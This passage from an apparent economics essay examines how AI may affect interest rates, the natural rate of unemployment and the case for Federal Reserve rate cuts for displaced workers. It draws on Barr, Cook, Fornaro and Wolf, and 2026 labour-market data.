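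Chow and colleagues acknowledge some cases in which fast growth would not raise rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if a steady flow of new products keeps extra money as valuable as before. Caleb Maresca of New York University models a case in which rates fall, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI that automates most work raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, and the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. The boom makes owners of risky assets richer, but the people who buy safe bonds may share little of that gain and may expect their wages to become less valuable, so they save more. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had found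 that rates could rise before such AI arrives, as people compete to hold wealth. Whether AI raises or lowers rates seems to depend on who receives the gains.

Andrews and Farboodi instead studied how yields change when news about AI arrives. They collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury yields in the weeks before and after. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The fall tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers had early access, and it lasted about six weeks afterwards.

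Many other events move bond yields, so the two economists repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates. With windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a change as large as the real one about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for the many bonds tested. With 30-day windows the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

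Andrews and Farboodi then grouped the releases by whether the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the arrival of general artificial intelligence moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the other 13, where it moved later. Yields still fell after the first group of releases when they left out any one, two or three releases, controlled for economic surprises, or looked at each period separately, although some of the declines were no longer statistically significant.

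Taken literally, the growth formula with γ = 2 implies that when yields fall by about 0.1 points after an average release, investors expect consumption to grow by 0.049 points a year less. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points, most of the growth that Americans normally expect. The model's alternative explanation is that investors came to think extinction, or a world of unlimited plenty, less likely. Andrews and Farboodi consider the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they discuss explanations in which growth expectations rise while yields fall.

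Two of these are the models by Maresca and Caballero, in which AI gains go mainly to people who own shares or save a lot. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, who discuss the puzzle in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, have proposed another. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, so Treasury bonds would become safer and investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the cost of insuring against a US government default should fall around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it. They found none in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chip maker Nvidia either, which is awkward for explanations that depend on gains to shareholders. (Much of the gain could have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares did not trade publicly in those years.)

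None of the explanations easily accounts for why disappointing releases didn't raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't bad news, since forecasters on average still became slightly more confident of human-level AI by 2040. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. That would fit an explanation based on who receives the gains, because a free model spreads them more widely, but it could also reflect differences between the companies or the dates.

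Company spending suggests much more optimism than bond yields do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that the five largest US technology firms, which invested $380 billion in 2025, risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They use a model to infer from this spending that expected economic growth is high but very uncertain, and the uncertainty would itself hold down yields on safe bonds. Companies and bond investors also need not agree about the odds of a boom. Shareholders keep most of the profit if it comes, while lenders bear part of the loss if it doesn't, so a company can have good reason to invest for a boom that most bond investors think unlikely.

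## Telling structural from cyclical unemployment

AI can also affect the right policy rate through the natural rate of unemployment, u*. Under the simple rule described earlier, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 5.5 percent with u* unchanged would lower the prescribed rate from 5.35 to 3.85 percent, close to the FOMC's current rate. If u* also rose by 1.5 points, the rule would still prescribe 5.35 percent.

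Unemployment is cyclical when it comes from too little spending and structural when it comes from a mismatch between workers and jobs. A central bank that mistakes structural unemployment for cyclical will set its interest rate too low, and inflation will rise. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will set the rate too high, and people will stay out of work whom employers would otherwise have hired. Some of them lose skills and contacts while they wait, so cyclical unemployment can become structural.

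Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026) quotes Lisa Cook's warning that in a productivity boom "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack", where slack means labour that more spending would put to use. Barr adds that policymakers may struggle to tell structural from cyclical unemployment in real time, partly because some areas of the labour market may change structurally while others don't.

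A single layoff can cause both structural and cyclical unemployment. If an insurer replaces a clerk with software and the only vacancies nearby are for electricians and nurses, her unemployment is structural. She also stops buying lunch at the café near her old office, and if the café lets a waiter go as a result, his unemployment is cyclical.

### Barr's three scenarios

In his February 2026 speech, Barr described three paths for AI. In one, gradual adoption, AI spreads somewhat like earlier technologies, perhaps a bit faster. Some occupations shrink and new ones appear. Unemployment may rise somewhat for a while because workers have the wrong skills, but many have time to retrain. In an earlier version with two scenarios, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Barr (2025) expected labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) to stay high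 in the gradual case. He thought it might rise if better pay attracted more people and better health care allowed more older or disabled people to work.

The second path is a "jobless boom", in which AI agents replace many professional and service workers, and robots and self-driving vehicles replace many factory workers and drivers. Layoffs soar and unemployment becomes widespread. Labor force participation then declines over time, because a large part of the population is "essentially unemployable".

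On the third path, progress stalls because developers run short of training data, electricity or capital. Productivity gains are modest and fade. Barr thinks the main risk then moves from the labour market to the financial sector.

Barr describes these paths in words. Translated into the terms of the policy rule, they look roughly like this:

| Scenario | Natural rate of unemployment, u* | Participation |
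|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | Rises a little for a time | Stays high, may rise |
| Jobless boom | Rises a lot | Falls over time |
| Stalled progress | Changes little; an investment bust would cause cyclical unemployment | Changes little, unless a bust discourages people from looking for work |

Falling participation could make a jobless boom hard to recognise. In a labour force of 100 people, with 96 employed and 4 looking for work, the unemployment rate is 4 percent. If AI displaces 6 of the 96, the rate rises to 10 percent. If those 6 then stop looking for work, statisticians no longer count them in the labour force, and the rate falls to 4.3 percent (4 out of 94), close to where it started, even though 6 fewer people have jobs.

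Even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, Barr's 2025 speech warns that unemployment could stay higher if the technology changes too fast for workers to keep up. Leaving aside people who enter or leave the labour force, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who lose their jobs each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find one. If s is 1 percent and f is 24 percent, unemployment is 4 percent. If faster turnover raises s to 1.4 percent, unemployment rises to 5.5 percent, even though displaced workers find new jobs as quickly as before. A fall in f from 24 to about 17 percent has the same effect without a single extra layoff.

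In remarks from the Federal Reserve (2026), Cook raised the possibility that AI could displace workers before new jobs appear, raising unemployment and lowering labor force participation during the transition.

In February, Barr thought the research best fitted gradual adoption, though he did not rule out more extreme outcomes. National figures may not soon show whether he is right. Money and Banking reports that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected similar unemployment rates whether AI progress was slow or rapid, and expected most of the change in participation to take decades. Researchers have therefore looked for early effects among workers whose tasks AI can do best.

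### What the employment studies have found

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment fell by 13 percent, relative to others, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. According to Barr, employment in this group declined relative to both young workers in less exposed fields and experienced workers in the same line of work.

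The two comparisons rule out some simple explanations. A halt in hiring beginners of every kind would have hurt young workers in less exposed fields just as much, and a general contraction of the software industry would have hurt experienced developers too. But a software slump in which firms kept their experienced staff and stopped recruiting could produce the same pattern without AI, and the resulting unemployment would be cyclical, at least at first.

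The 13 percent decline is also relative to the comparison group. If employment in that group grew by 5 percent, employment among the exposed beginners fell by about 9 percent.

Barr also mentions research using résumés and job advertisements that reaches a similar conclusion about young workers. But according to Money and Banking, Martha Gimbel and her co-authors find that the mix of occupations has been broadly stable. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should be shrinking as a share of employment.

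Both findings can be correct. In an occupation with 100,000 workers, of whom 8,000 are under 26, a 13 percent fall in employment among the young removes about 1,000 jobs, or 1 percent of the total. If employers hired the same number of experienced workers, the occupation's total employment would not change. If, for illustration, exposed beginners make up 1 percent of all workers nationally, a 13 percent fall in their employment would raise the national unemployment rate by little more than 0.1 percentage points, even if none of those affected found other work.

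AI can also change what people do without changing their occupation. A study by Simon and colleagues, cited by Money and Banking, found that most of AI's impact so far has been on activities within jobs. Menaka Hampole and her co-authors, whom Barr cites, found that AI replaces labour in particular tasks, but total employment changes little because workers spend more time on complementary tasks and firms expand elsewhere. A paralegal who no longer searches old cases may spend the time talking to clients, and employment statistics will not show the change.

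Surveys also suggest that firms expect to adjust to AI partly by retraining their existing staff. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, about half of the businesses in New York and New Jersey that planned to use AI within six months expected to retrain their staff. In the following year's survey, some firms using AI reported limited layoffs and reduced hiring plans, but a much larger share planned to retrain people. The retraining was only planned, however, and a firm can keep all its present employees while hiring fewer new ones, which hurts applicants but doesn't show up in layoff counts.

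Some of the unemployment among recent graduates may be structural. Cook said in February that their unemployment rate had risen over the last few years while some employers were using AI for entry-level tasks, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. Overall unemployment was 4.3 percent at the time, and layoffs were low. But any slowdown in hiring hurts graduates more than other workers, because they have no job to stay in. Barr points out that starting a career in a weak labour market can reduce a person's earnings for a long time, so the harm may last even if the cause is temporary.

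The newest figures complicate the case that AI is displacing workers. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that vacancies in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. Total vacancies rose by only 214,000, so they fell by about 56,000 elsewhere. One month's increase could easily reverse, and the new vacancies may be for experienced people. Still, employers would be unlikely to advertise for more workers if they expected AI to replace them.

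### Vacancies, hiring and pay

The Beveridge curve plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate, and it usually slopes downward. In a slump, firms advertise fewer jobs and more people are out of work, so the economy moves down along the curve. When workers lack the skills employers want, vacancies stay open while people remain unemployed. Both rates can then be high at once, and the curve shifts outward.

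If unemployment rose to 5.5 percent, the likely cause would be weak spending if the vacancy rate fell, but mismatch would be the better explanation if vacancies stayed where they are. Recent data suggest a movement up the Beveridge curve. The vacancy rate rose from 4 percent in December 2025 to 4.6 percent in October 2026, the highest since May 2024, while unemployment fell from 4.3 percent early in the year to 4.1 percent in October. October's 7.7 million vacancies (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October*, 2026) work out at about 1.1 for each unemployed person.

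The FOMC could still misread the curve in a jobless boom. If AI reduces the need for workers almost everywhere, firms will lay people off and advertise fewer jobs, so the economy will move down the curve as it does in a recession. Output would help distinguish the two, since it falls or stagnates in a recession but grows strongly in a jobless boom. An outward shift can also be ambiguous. It may mean that workers have the wrong skills, that unemployed people are searching less hard, or that firms are advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

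Regis Barnichon and Andrew Figura separate these causes using worker flows, the numbers of people who move each month between employment, unemployment and being outside the labour force. Money and Banking recommends their method because it distinguishes changes in labour demand, labour supply and the efficiency of matching. If unemployed people find jobs more slowly even though there are as many vacancies for each of them as before, matching has probably worsened. Worse matching isn't needed to explain a fall in hiring if vacancies have become scarce. Flows may also reveal AI-driven changes that don't alter the mix of occupations.

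Other figures help identify why unemployment has risen, though none is decisive. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives the latest numbers for hours and hourly pay, and Irwin gives the latest numbers for vacancies and layoffs.

| Indicator | If spending is too weak | If workers and jobs are mismatched | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancy rate | Falls | Stays high or rises | 4.6 percent (October) |
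| Layoffs | Rise in many industries | Rise mainly in exposed occupations | 1 percent of jobs a month (October) |
| Weekly hours | Fall, as firms cut shifts | Change little | 34.4 hours (November) |
| Hourly pay | Grows more slowly | Grows quickly where skills are scarce | Up 3 percent over the year (November) |

Layoffs are near historic lows, but employers aren't hiring much either. The hiring rate was 3.4 percent in October, and the share of workers who quit fell slightly to 2.1 percent, which suggests that people aren't very confident of finding a better job. In February, Barr called a similar combination a "delicate balance" because it leaves the labour market vulnerable to shocks. When few firms are hiring, even a modest rise in layoffs can push unemployment up quickly.

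Figures on how long people have been unemployed can mislead. The typical unemployed person in November had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years, and 28 percent had been looking for at least 27 weeks. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, attributes this to a fall in short-term unemployment while longer-term unemployment stayed about the same. If 25 of 100 unemployed people have been looking for a long time and 10 of the others find work, the long-term share rises from 25 to 28 percent, although nobody is worse off. Berger reads this as improvement, and he is right that things have not got worse for the long-term unemployed. But their numbers have not fallen while others found work, as one would also expect if some of them were structurally unemployed.

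### How many new jobs the economy needs

Job growth can be weak because employers want fewer workers or because fewer workers are available. Economists compare job growth with break-even employment growth, the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate constant. At 4 percent unemployment, that number is about 96,000 if the labour force grows by 100,000 people a month, and zero if the labour force doesn't grow.

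Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou estimate in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue* that the break-even number peaked at about 250,000 a month in 2023, fell to about 10,000 by July 2025 and averaged minus 3,000 over the rest of that year. The main cause was a fall in net immigration. They estimate from immigration court records and other data that 548,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the country than entered it in 2025.

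Immigration continued to fall in 2026. Wendy Edelberg and Tara Watson of the Brookings Institution and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave the United States this year than enter it, legally or otherwise. Brown (2026), in *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time*, reports that they expect about 500,000 more births than deaths, so the population would shrink by about 115,000 at the midpoint of their migration range. The three estimate that break-even job growth is 25,000 a month in 2026, according to Gooding (2026), in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*.

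The three economists expect lower immigration to have little effect on inflation, since immigrants spend money as well as work. But it could worsen the mismatch between workers and jobs. Employers in construction and elder care, which rely heavily on immigrants, already report labor shortages. A displaced insurance clerk is unlikely to become a bricklayer, and AI will not take over bricklaying soon.

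Participation is harder to interpret. It fell by half a percentage point between January and August 2026, to 61.6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Retirement lowers participation as the population ages, and lower interest rates won't bring many retirees back to work. Other people leave the labor force because they can't find a job. They aren't counted as unemployed, whether they are out of work because of weak demand or displacement.

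Estimates of break-even job growth can hide this difference. Cheremukhin and colleagues base theirs on the recent trend in participation because they can't tell in real time why people are leaving the labour force. If AI drove discouraged workers out, the break-even number would fall and weak job growth would look healthy. With participation held constant, their estimate for the end of 2025 is about 30,000 jobs a month instead of roughly zero. Even if discouragement explained the whole gap between the two estimates, the lower one would miss about 400,000 people a year, just over 0.2 percent of the labour force.

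There is little sign of discouragement on that scale. In August, 441,000 people had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs for them, little changed from July. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is another useful check, since few of them are retired. It was 80.7 percent in November, the same as in October.

### The November 2026 figures

Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected employers to add 86,000 jobs, according to ABC News' *What does the weak jobs report mean for interest rates?* (2026). Statisticians also cut the totals for September and October by 78,000 jobs, lowering September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000.

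The monthly figures are noisy, however. In 2026 they ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics described November's payrolls as "essentially unchanged" (Newsroom America, 2026, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*). Over three months, employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month, above the break-even estimate of 25,000. Two years earlier, the same average would have pointed to rising unemployment.

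The unemployment rate fell from 4.14 to 4.03 percent before rounding, and it also fell by 0.11 points over three months. Job growth explains only about 0.04 points of the three-month fall. Employers added about 66,000 more jobs than were needed to hold the rate steady, in a labour force of roughly 171 million. People giving up looking for work can't easily explain the rest, since participation rose from 61.6 percent in August to 61.8 percent in November. The payroll figures come from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, and the two often disagree for a few months.

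Berger points to an experimental series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics that shows the labour force growing by 337,000 over the past year, or 28,000 people a month, which fits the break-even estimate well. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by a million, but that figure is misleading. Each January, statisticians adopt new population estimates without revising the earlier months, so a comparison across January mixes real changes with a change in method. The experimental series corrects for this.

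Nor do the losses look much like displacement by AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transport and warehousing 13,000, whereas AI is best at office work. Weak household spending or a shortage of immigrant workers seems a likelier cause. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs and construction 8,000, with AI investment helping factories in particular. (The information industry did lose jobs in August, and AI is a more plausible cause there.)

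Economists still disagree about what the report means. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a labour market with little hiring and little firing. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas sees a new normal in which jobs grow slowly and productivity contributes more to economic growth. Berger thinks the labour market has been slowly improving all year and expects the improvement to continue into early 2027, although higher interest rates may later slow or reverse it.

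Berger's reading fits the vacancy and unemployment data best, but slow wage growth is a reason for caution. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year, the slowest pace in more than five years, according to Long. If the economy were as close to running out of workers as Weinberg believes, employers would probably be bidding up pay. Slow wage growth also counts against a large AI-driven rise in u*, because such a rise would put unemployment well below its natural rate, and wage growth should then be picking up. Fear of AI could be holding wages down, as fear of job loss did in 1996, but that would lower u* for as long as it lasted.

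The FOMC's longer-run estimate of 4.2 percent for u* may therefore be too high. If the true figure were 3.7 percent, the simple rule would prescribe a policy rate of 4.85 percent instead of 5.35. That is still well above the current range, because most of the prescribed rate comes from inflation.

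## What lower interest rates can do for displaced workers

If AI displaces large numbers of workers, many people will expect the Federal Reserve to cut its policy rate, as it does when unemployment rises for other reasons. Whether that would help depends on which jobs the displaced workers can do and who receives the income they lose.

### Cook's case against relying on rate cuts

In February 2026, Cook gave reasons to doubt that lower interest rates would do much for displaced workers. In the scenario she described, AI raises productivity, so output keeps growing strongly even while turnover in the labour market pushes up unemployment. The economy is already producing about as much as it can without inflation rising, so the higher unemployment doesn't reflect spare capacity. If the FOMC cut its rate, spending would rise but output couldn't rise much, so any fall in unemployment would come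 with higher inflation. Cook still saw some role for monetary policy, but she thought education and workforce policies could target the problem better.

The argument holds only if displaced workers cannot readily fill the jobs that extra spending creates, a premise Cook left implicit. If lower mortgage rates lead to more house building, builders need electricians, and a laid-off insurance clerk can't do that work. Builders bid for electricians who already have jobs, so wages and house prices rise while the clerk stays unemployed. If she could start on the building site next month, a rate cut would put her to work with little added inflation.

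Most displaced workers could do some other job. A clerk could work in a shop or a hotel, though probably for less pay. If displaced workers can fill one in four of the jobs that a rate cut creates, the FOMC would have to bring about a million new jobs to re-employ 250,000 of them, and employers would need 750,000 other people to fill the rest. With unemployment at 4 percent, employers would find many of those people only by outbidding one another, which would push up prices. The same rate cut would raise prices much less after a slump, with unemployment at 8 percent, because many experienced people would be looking for work.

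Barr expects the disruption to be painful but relatively short. Rate cuts take time to raise spending, so much of the increase could arrive after many displaced workers have already found jobs.

### When displacement lowers demand

Cook's argument also assumes that total spending keeps up with what the economy can produce. Spending may fall short because of the same shift in income from workers to owners that can lower the neutral rate. Suppose a million workers each lose $60,000 a year and would have spent 80 percent of it. The owners of the firms that replaced them gain the same total and spend 10 percent of it.

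| | Change in income | Share spent | Change in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | −$60 billion | 80 percent | −$48 billion |
| Owners | +$60 billion | 10 percent | +$6 billion |
| Total | 0 | | −$42 billion |

Consumption falls by $42 billion unless something else changes. If companies invest an additional $42 billion, total spending stays the same. If they don't, shops and restaurants lose customers and lay people off, even though nobody has automated their work. A lower interest rate can then help by encouraging other households and firms to spend.

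The fall in consumption in this example depends on who gains. If competition forces firms to pass half of their savings on to customers, and customers spend 80 percent of that money, consumption falls by only $21 billion. Unemployment benefits would also soften the loss for some months.

The lost spending adds much less to unemployment than the displacement that causes it. In an economy of about $30 trillion, $42 billion is 0.14 percent of output. By Okun's law, losing that much would raise unemployment by about 0.07 percentage points, or roughly 120,000 people. If the first layoffs led to others and the loss doubled, the number would be 240,000. Their unemployment is cyclical, so lower rates could bring their jobs back. But the million displaced workers add almost 0.6 points to unemployment. Under the simple policy rule, the lost spending would justify a rate cut of about 0.07 to 0.14 points,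 less than one ordinary cut. If the displaced workers could readily take other jobs, the rule would prescribe a cut of around 0.7 points. So even when displacement lowers demand, the case for a large cut depends mostly on Cook's premise being wrong.

In 2026, growth in AI investment is more than filling a gap of this size, even though much of the money goes on imports.

### What the pandemic model implies for AI

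A loss of income doesn't always cause a shortage of demand. If everyone makes the same product and some people can't work, supply falls by the value of what they would have made. Demand falls by no more than that, because people can't cut their spending by more than the income they lose.

Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues showed in *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19* (2020) that the conclusion can change when there are several industries. Suppose a pandemic closes restaurants. Cooks and waiters lose their pay and, if they can't borrow, stop buying clothes. Diners who still have jobs may spend the money they save on meals on clothes, or they may keep it until the restaurants reopen. If enough of them keep it, clothing shops lose business even though they can stay open.

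When everyone can borrow or is insured against lost income, demand falls short only if people are more willing to postpone spending than to switch to other goods. Borrowing limits make a shortage of demand more likely, because displaced cooks and waiters then have to cut their spending sharply.

The model only partly fits AI. An insurer that replaces its clerks still sells insurance, perhaps more cheaply, so its customers have no reason to postpone spending. Workers in the model also return to their old jobs after one period, while the clerks may never get theirs back. But AI, like the shock in the model, does reduce the income of people who can't borrow. Guerrieri and colleagues also mention a "redistributive" shock, which lowers what some people can earn, raises what others can, and can reduce consumption by more than it reduces the economy's capacity. This is closer to AI, although AI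 raises total capacity, so demand can be too weak even if consumption doesn't fall.

Their results on labour mobility bear on Cook's premise. If some restaurant workers can move to other industries, the recession is milder, but output falls further below potential, because each worker who can move raises potential output more than they raise spending. Retraining therefore makes rate cuts more useful, because extra spending can then employ people it could not have employed before.

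In the pandemic model, all extra spending goes to workers in industries that are still open, so none of it reaches those who lost their pay. Something similar could happen with AI. If lower rates lead people to buy and insure more cars, insurers can use software to handle the additional claims without hiring more staff.

### An AI slump and the inflation cost of avoiding it

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models the demand shortage in the specific case of AI. In the model, advances in AI let capital perform tasks that only workers could do before. Workers spend everything they earn, while the wealthy owners of capital value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. Without this assumption about owners, the shortage would largely disappear, because in simpler models people sooner or later spend most of a lasting rise in income.

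In their numerical example, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent, and potential output eventually rises by 10 percent. But if the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged, actual output falls from 100 to about 93. Owners still receive about 40, which is 43 percent of the lower output, while workers' income falls by about 12 percent, from 60 to 53. When many firms automate to cut costs, together they reduce their customers' incomes, and weak sales then discourage investment too.

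This shock is much larger than the loss of a million jobs, since three percent of a $30 trillion economy is $900 billion, or the pay of 15 million workers at $60,000 each. Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative and don't predict a slump. They also note that AI could raise demand by speeding up scientific discovery, an effect their model leaves out.

The central bank can prevent the slump in this model, but inflation rises at first. Because firms need fewer workers for the tasks that remain, they will employ everyone only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through higher prices. Productivity gains lower inflation, and after some years of investment they bring it slightly below target. The early inflation is worst when AI replaces many workers but makes production only a little more efficient. If the central bank prevents any rise in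 inflation, unemployment rises at the start.

Workers in this model can do any task that AI hasn't taken over, so there is no mismatch of skills. The trade-off between inflation and unemployment that Cook described can therefore arise even if her premise about displaced workers is wrong.

### Borrowing costs and the choice between machines and workers

Interest rates also affect whether a firm wants to automate. Suppose a system that costs $200,000 and loses a fifth of its value each year can replace a clerk whose pay and benefits cost $54,000 a year. If the firm borrows at 6 percent, the system costs $52,000 a year in depreciation and interest, so the firm buys it. At 8 percent, the system costs $56,000 a year, so the firm keeps the clerk.

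Fornaro and Wolf (2021), in *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation*, model how firms choose between using workers and automating. In their model, a lasting increase in interest rates first reduces employment, because people and firms spend less and replacing equipment takes time. Later, some firms use workers for tasks they would otherwise have automated. Employment recovers, but productivity is lower, perhaps permanently. Inflation can fall at first, then rise because lower productivity makes goods more expensive to produce.

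A lasting cut in interest rates first raises hiring and inflation. Firms then automate more, which raises productivity and holds prices down. A rate cut that creates jobs this year could thus encourage firms to replace some of those workers a few years later.

The model can reach full employment with either high or low interest rates, but workers earn more when rates are low and demand is strong. Firms then automate more, and they pay more because each worker produces more. With high rates and weak demand, firms own few machines and employ everyone at low wages. When technology widens the range of tasks that machines can do, however, unemployment can persist unless monetary or fiscal policy raises demand enough.

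Interest rates probably have little effect on whether firms choose AI or workers. As shown earlier, a one-point rise adds only about 4 percent to the yearly cost of a server, and a firm that rents AI by the task pays only the part of that increase its supplier passes on. If software does a clerk's work for a tenth of her pay, no plausible interest rate will save her job. Ferlaino (2026) argues in *The Dampened Automation Buffer* that standard models overstate how far firms replace machines with workers when rates rise, and so exaggerate both the initial fall in employment and the later recovery.

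Even a small effect could matter if firms are already automating too quickly. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that they are, because displaced workers take time to move to new occupations and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A clerk who retrains for a year may expect a decent salary afterwards, but a bank usually won't lend her a year's rent against that salary. Most of the gains from automation come later, after workers have moved to other jobs. Firms decide how fast to automate on behalf of shareholders, who can wait for those gains, while the clerk needs money now.

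Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation while workers are moving to other jobs, even if it doesn't care about inequality. In the 2022 version of their paper, this benefits people about as much as a 4 percent rise in consumption. Paying $10,000 to each worker in an automated occupation achieves less, because it does little for those who are still short of money a year or two later.

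Their model has no central bank, but it suggests a limit to what rate cuts can do. A lower policy rate is little use to someone whom banks won't lend to, and it makes automation slightly cheaper for her employer. Higher rates would be a poor way to slow automation, however, because they would also reduce hiring in the occupations she might move to. (A tax on automation would be more precise, but only elected governments can impose one.)

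### Whether a tight labour market helps people move

How easily a displaced clerk can find another job depends partly on how badly employers need staff. An employer who insists on experience when there are fifty applicants may decide to train someone when there are none. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* has a model in which employers in skilled occupations become choosier during recessions, and cites supporting studies of job advertisements. If this is right, some of what looks like a skills mismatch would disappear when demand is strong, and whether Cook's premise holds would depend partly on monetary policy.

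Displaced workers do much better when jobs are plentiful. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1974 and 2008. Over 20 years, with later losses given less weight, men displaced when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous pay, compared with 2.8 years for men displaced when it was above 8 percent. The figures cover men under 50 who had been in their job for at least three years, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2012).

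Some of the difference may reflect which workers lose their jobs in a recession and in which industries. Even if the state of the labour market explains all of it, the difference is much stronger evidence for preventing a slump than for pushing unemployment below 4 percent. The men displaced in good times still lost well over a year's pay.

Chodorow-Reich and Wieland (2020), in *Secular Labor Reallocation and Business Cycles*, come closer to isolating the effect of the labour market. For more than 200 US urban areas between 1980 and 2014, they predicted how much employment would shift between industries, based on each area's initial mix of industries and how those industries grew elsewhere in the country. They then compared areas with the same predicted job growth but different predicted shifts. At the low point of a recession, unemployment was about half a percentage point higher in areas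 where the shift was one standard deviation larger, and the difference faded during the recovery. In expansions, larger shifts made no difference to unemployment.

Their explanation is that growing industries raise wages in an expansion, which draws in job seekers. In a recession wages differ less between industries, and more of the adjustment takes the form of people in shrinking industries struggling to find work. In their model, the recession comes from an increase in the interest rate that borrowers face, so a central bank could plausibly influence how well workers adjust. (The model also predicts that shifts between industries reduce total vacancies. If so, a fall in vacancies doesn't rule out mismatch as clearly as the usual reading of the Beveridge curve implies.)

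Workers may find it harder to adjust to AI than to the changes in those data. A bookkeeper who loses her job at a steel mill can keep the books at a hospital, but not if hospitals have automated bookkeeping too. AI could also change the labour market faster than earlier industrial shifts did. The study compares recessions with expansions, so it doesn't show whether lower rates would help people move when the economy is already growing.

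Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation*, found that easier policy can speed up or slow workers' move between industries, depending on how wages adjust. Their model has a shrinking industry with unemployment and a growing one with a shortage of workers. Lower rates create some jobs in the shrinking industry, which encourages workers to stay, but they also raise pay in the growing industry if wages there are free to rise, which draws workers to it. With completely rigid wages, easier policy slows the move. In the main version of the model, where wages can rise but not fall, higher pay has the stronger effect, so easier policy speeds up the move.

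In both versions, too few workers move. A worker who leaves the shrinking industry improves the chances of those still looking for work there and eases the labor shortage in the growing one, but she has no reason to consider these benefits. When easier policy encourages people to move, it is therefore worth accepting more inflation than would otherwise be best.

The version of the model with rising wages seems to fit 2026 better, since builders have been raising pay for electricians and other scarce workers. But the model starts from stable prices, and all prices and wages become fully flexible after one period, so a burst of inflation can't make people expect lasting inflation. The optimal policy in the model accepts some inflation in exchange for faster adjustment. The actual economy already has that inflation, and adding to it would be riskier than in the model.

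### When each view holds

Cook is right that a rate cut would do little for workers who can't fill the available jobs, but it could help people who lose work because displaced workers spend less, as those who worry about demand argue. How much a cut would achieve overall depends mainly on three conditions.

| | Supports Cook's view | Supports a rate cut | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that displaced workers can do | Few without long retraining | Many, perhaps after brief training | Too little displacement to tell |
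| Spending by owners and companies | Replaces what displaced workers stop buying | Falls short of it | AI investment more than fills the gap |
| Inflation | At or above target | Below target, or clearly falling | 3.3 percent (core PCE) |

The second condition is likely to change first. In Fornaro and Wolf's 2026 simulation, the real neutral rate rises during the investment boom and later falls below its starting level, a path like the one Cook thought possible. A rate cut that would mostly raise prices during the AI buildout could therefore be necessary a few years later, or much sooner if investment suddenly stopped.

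## Setting interest rates when the benchmarks are unreliable

Whether a rate cut would help displaced workers depends partly on how much spare capacity the economy has, and official estimates of spare capacity have a poor record. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, who write Money and Banking, compared the first estimate of each quarter's output gap, from the Federal Reserve's staff or the Congressional Budget Office, with the current estimate. Across 111 quarters since 1993, the two differed by 1.2 percentage points on average. In 21 of those quarters they had opposite signs, meaning that economists first thought output was below potential and now think it was above, or the reverse.

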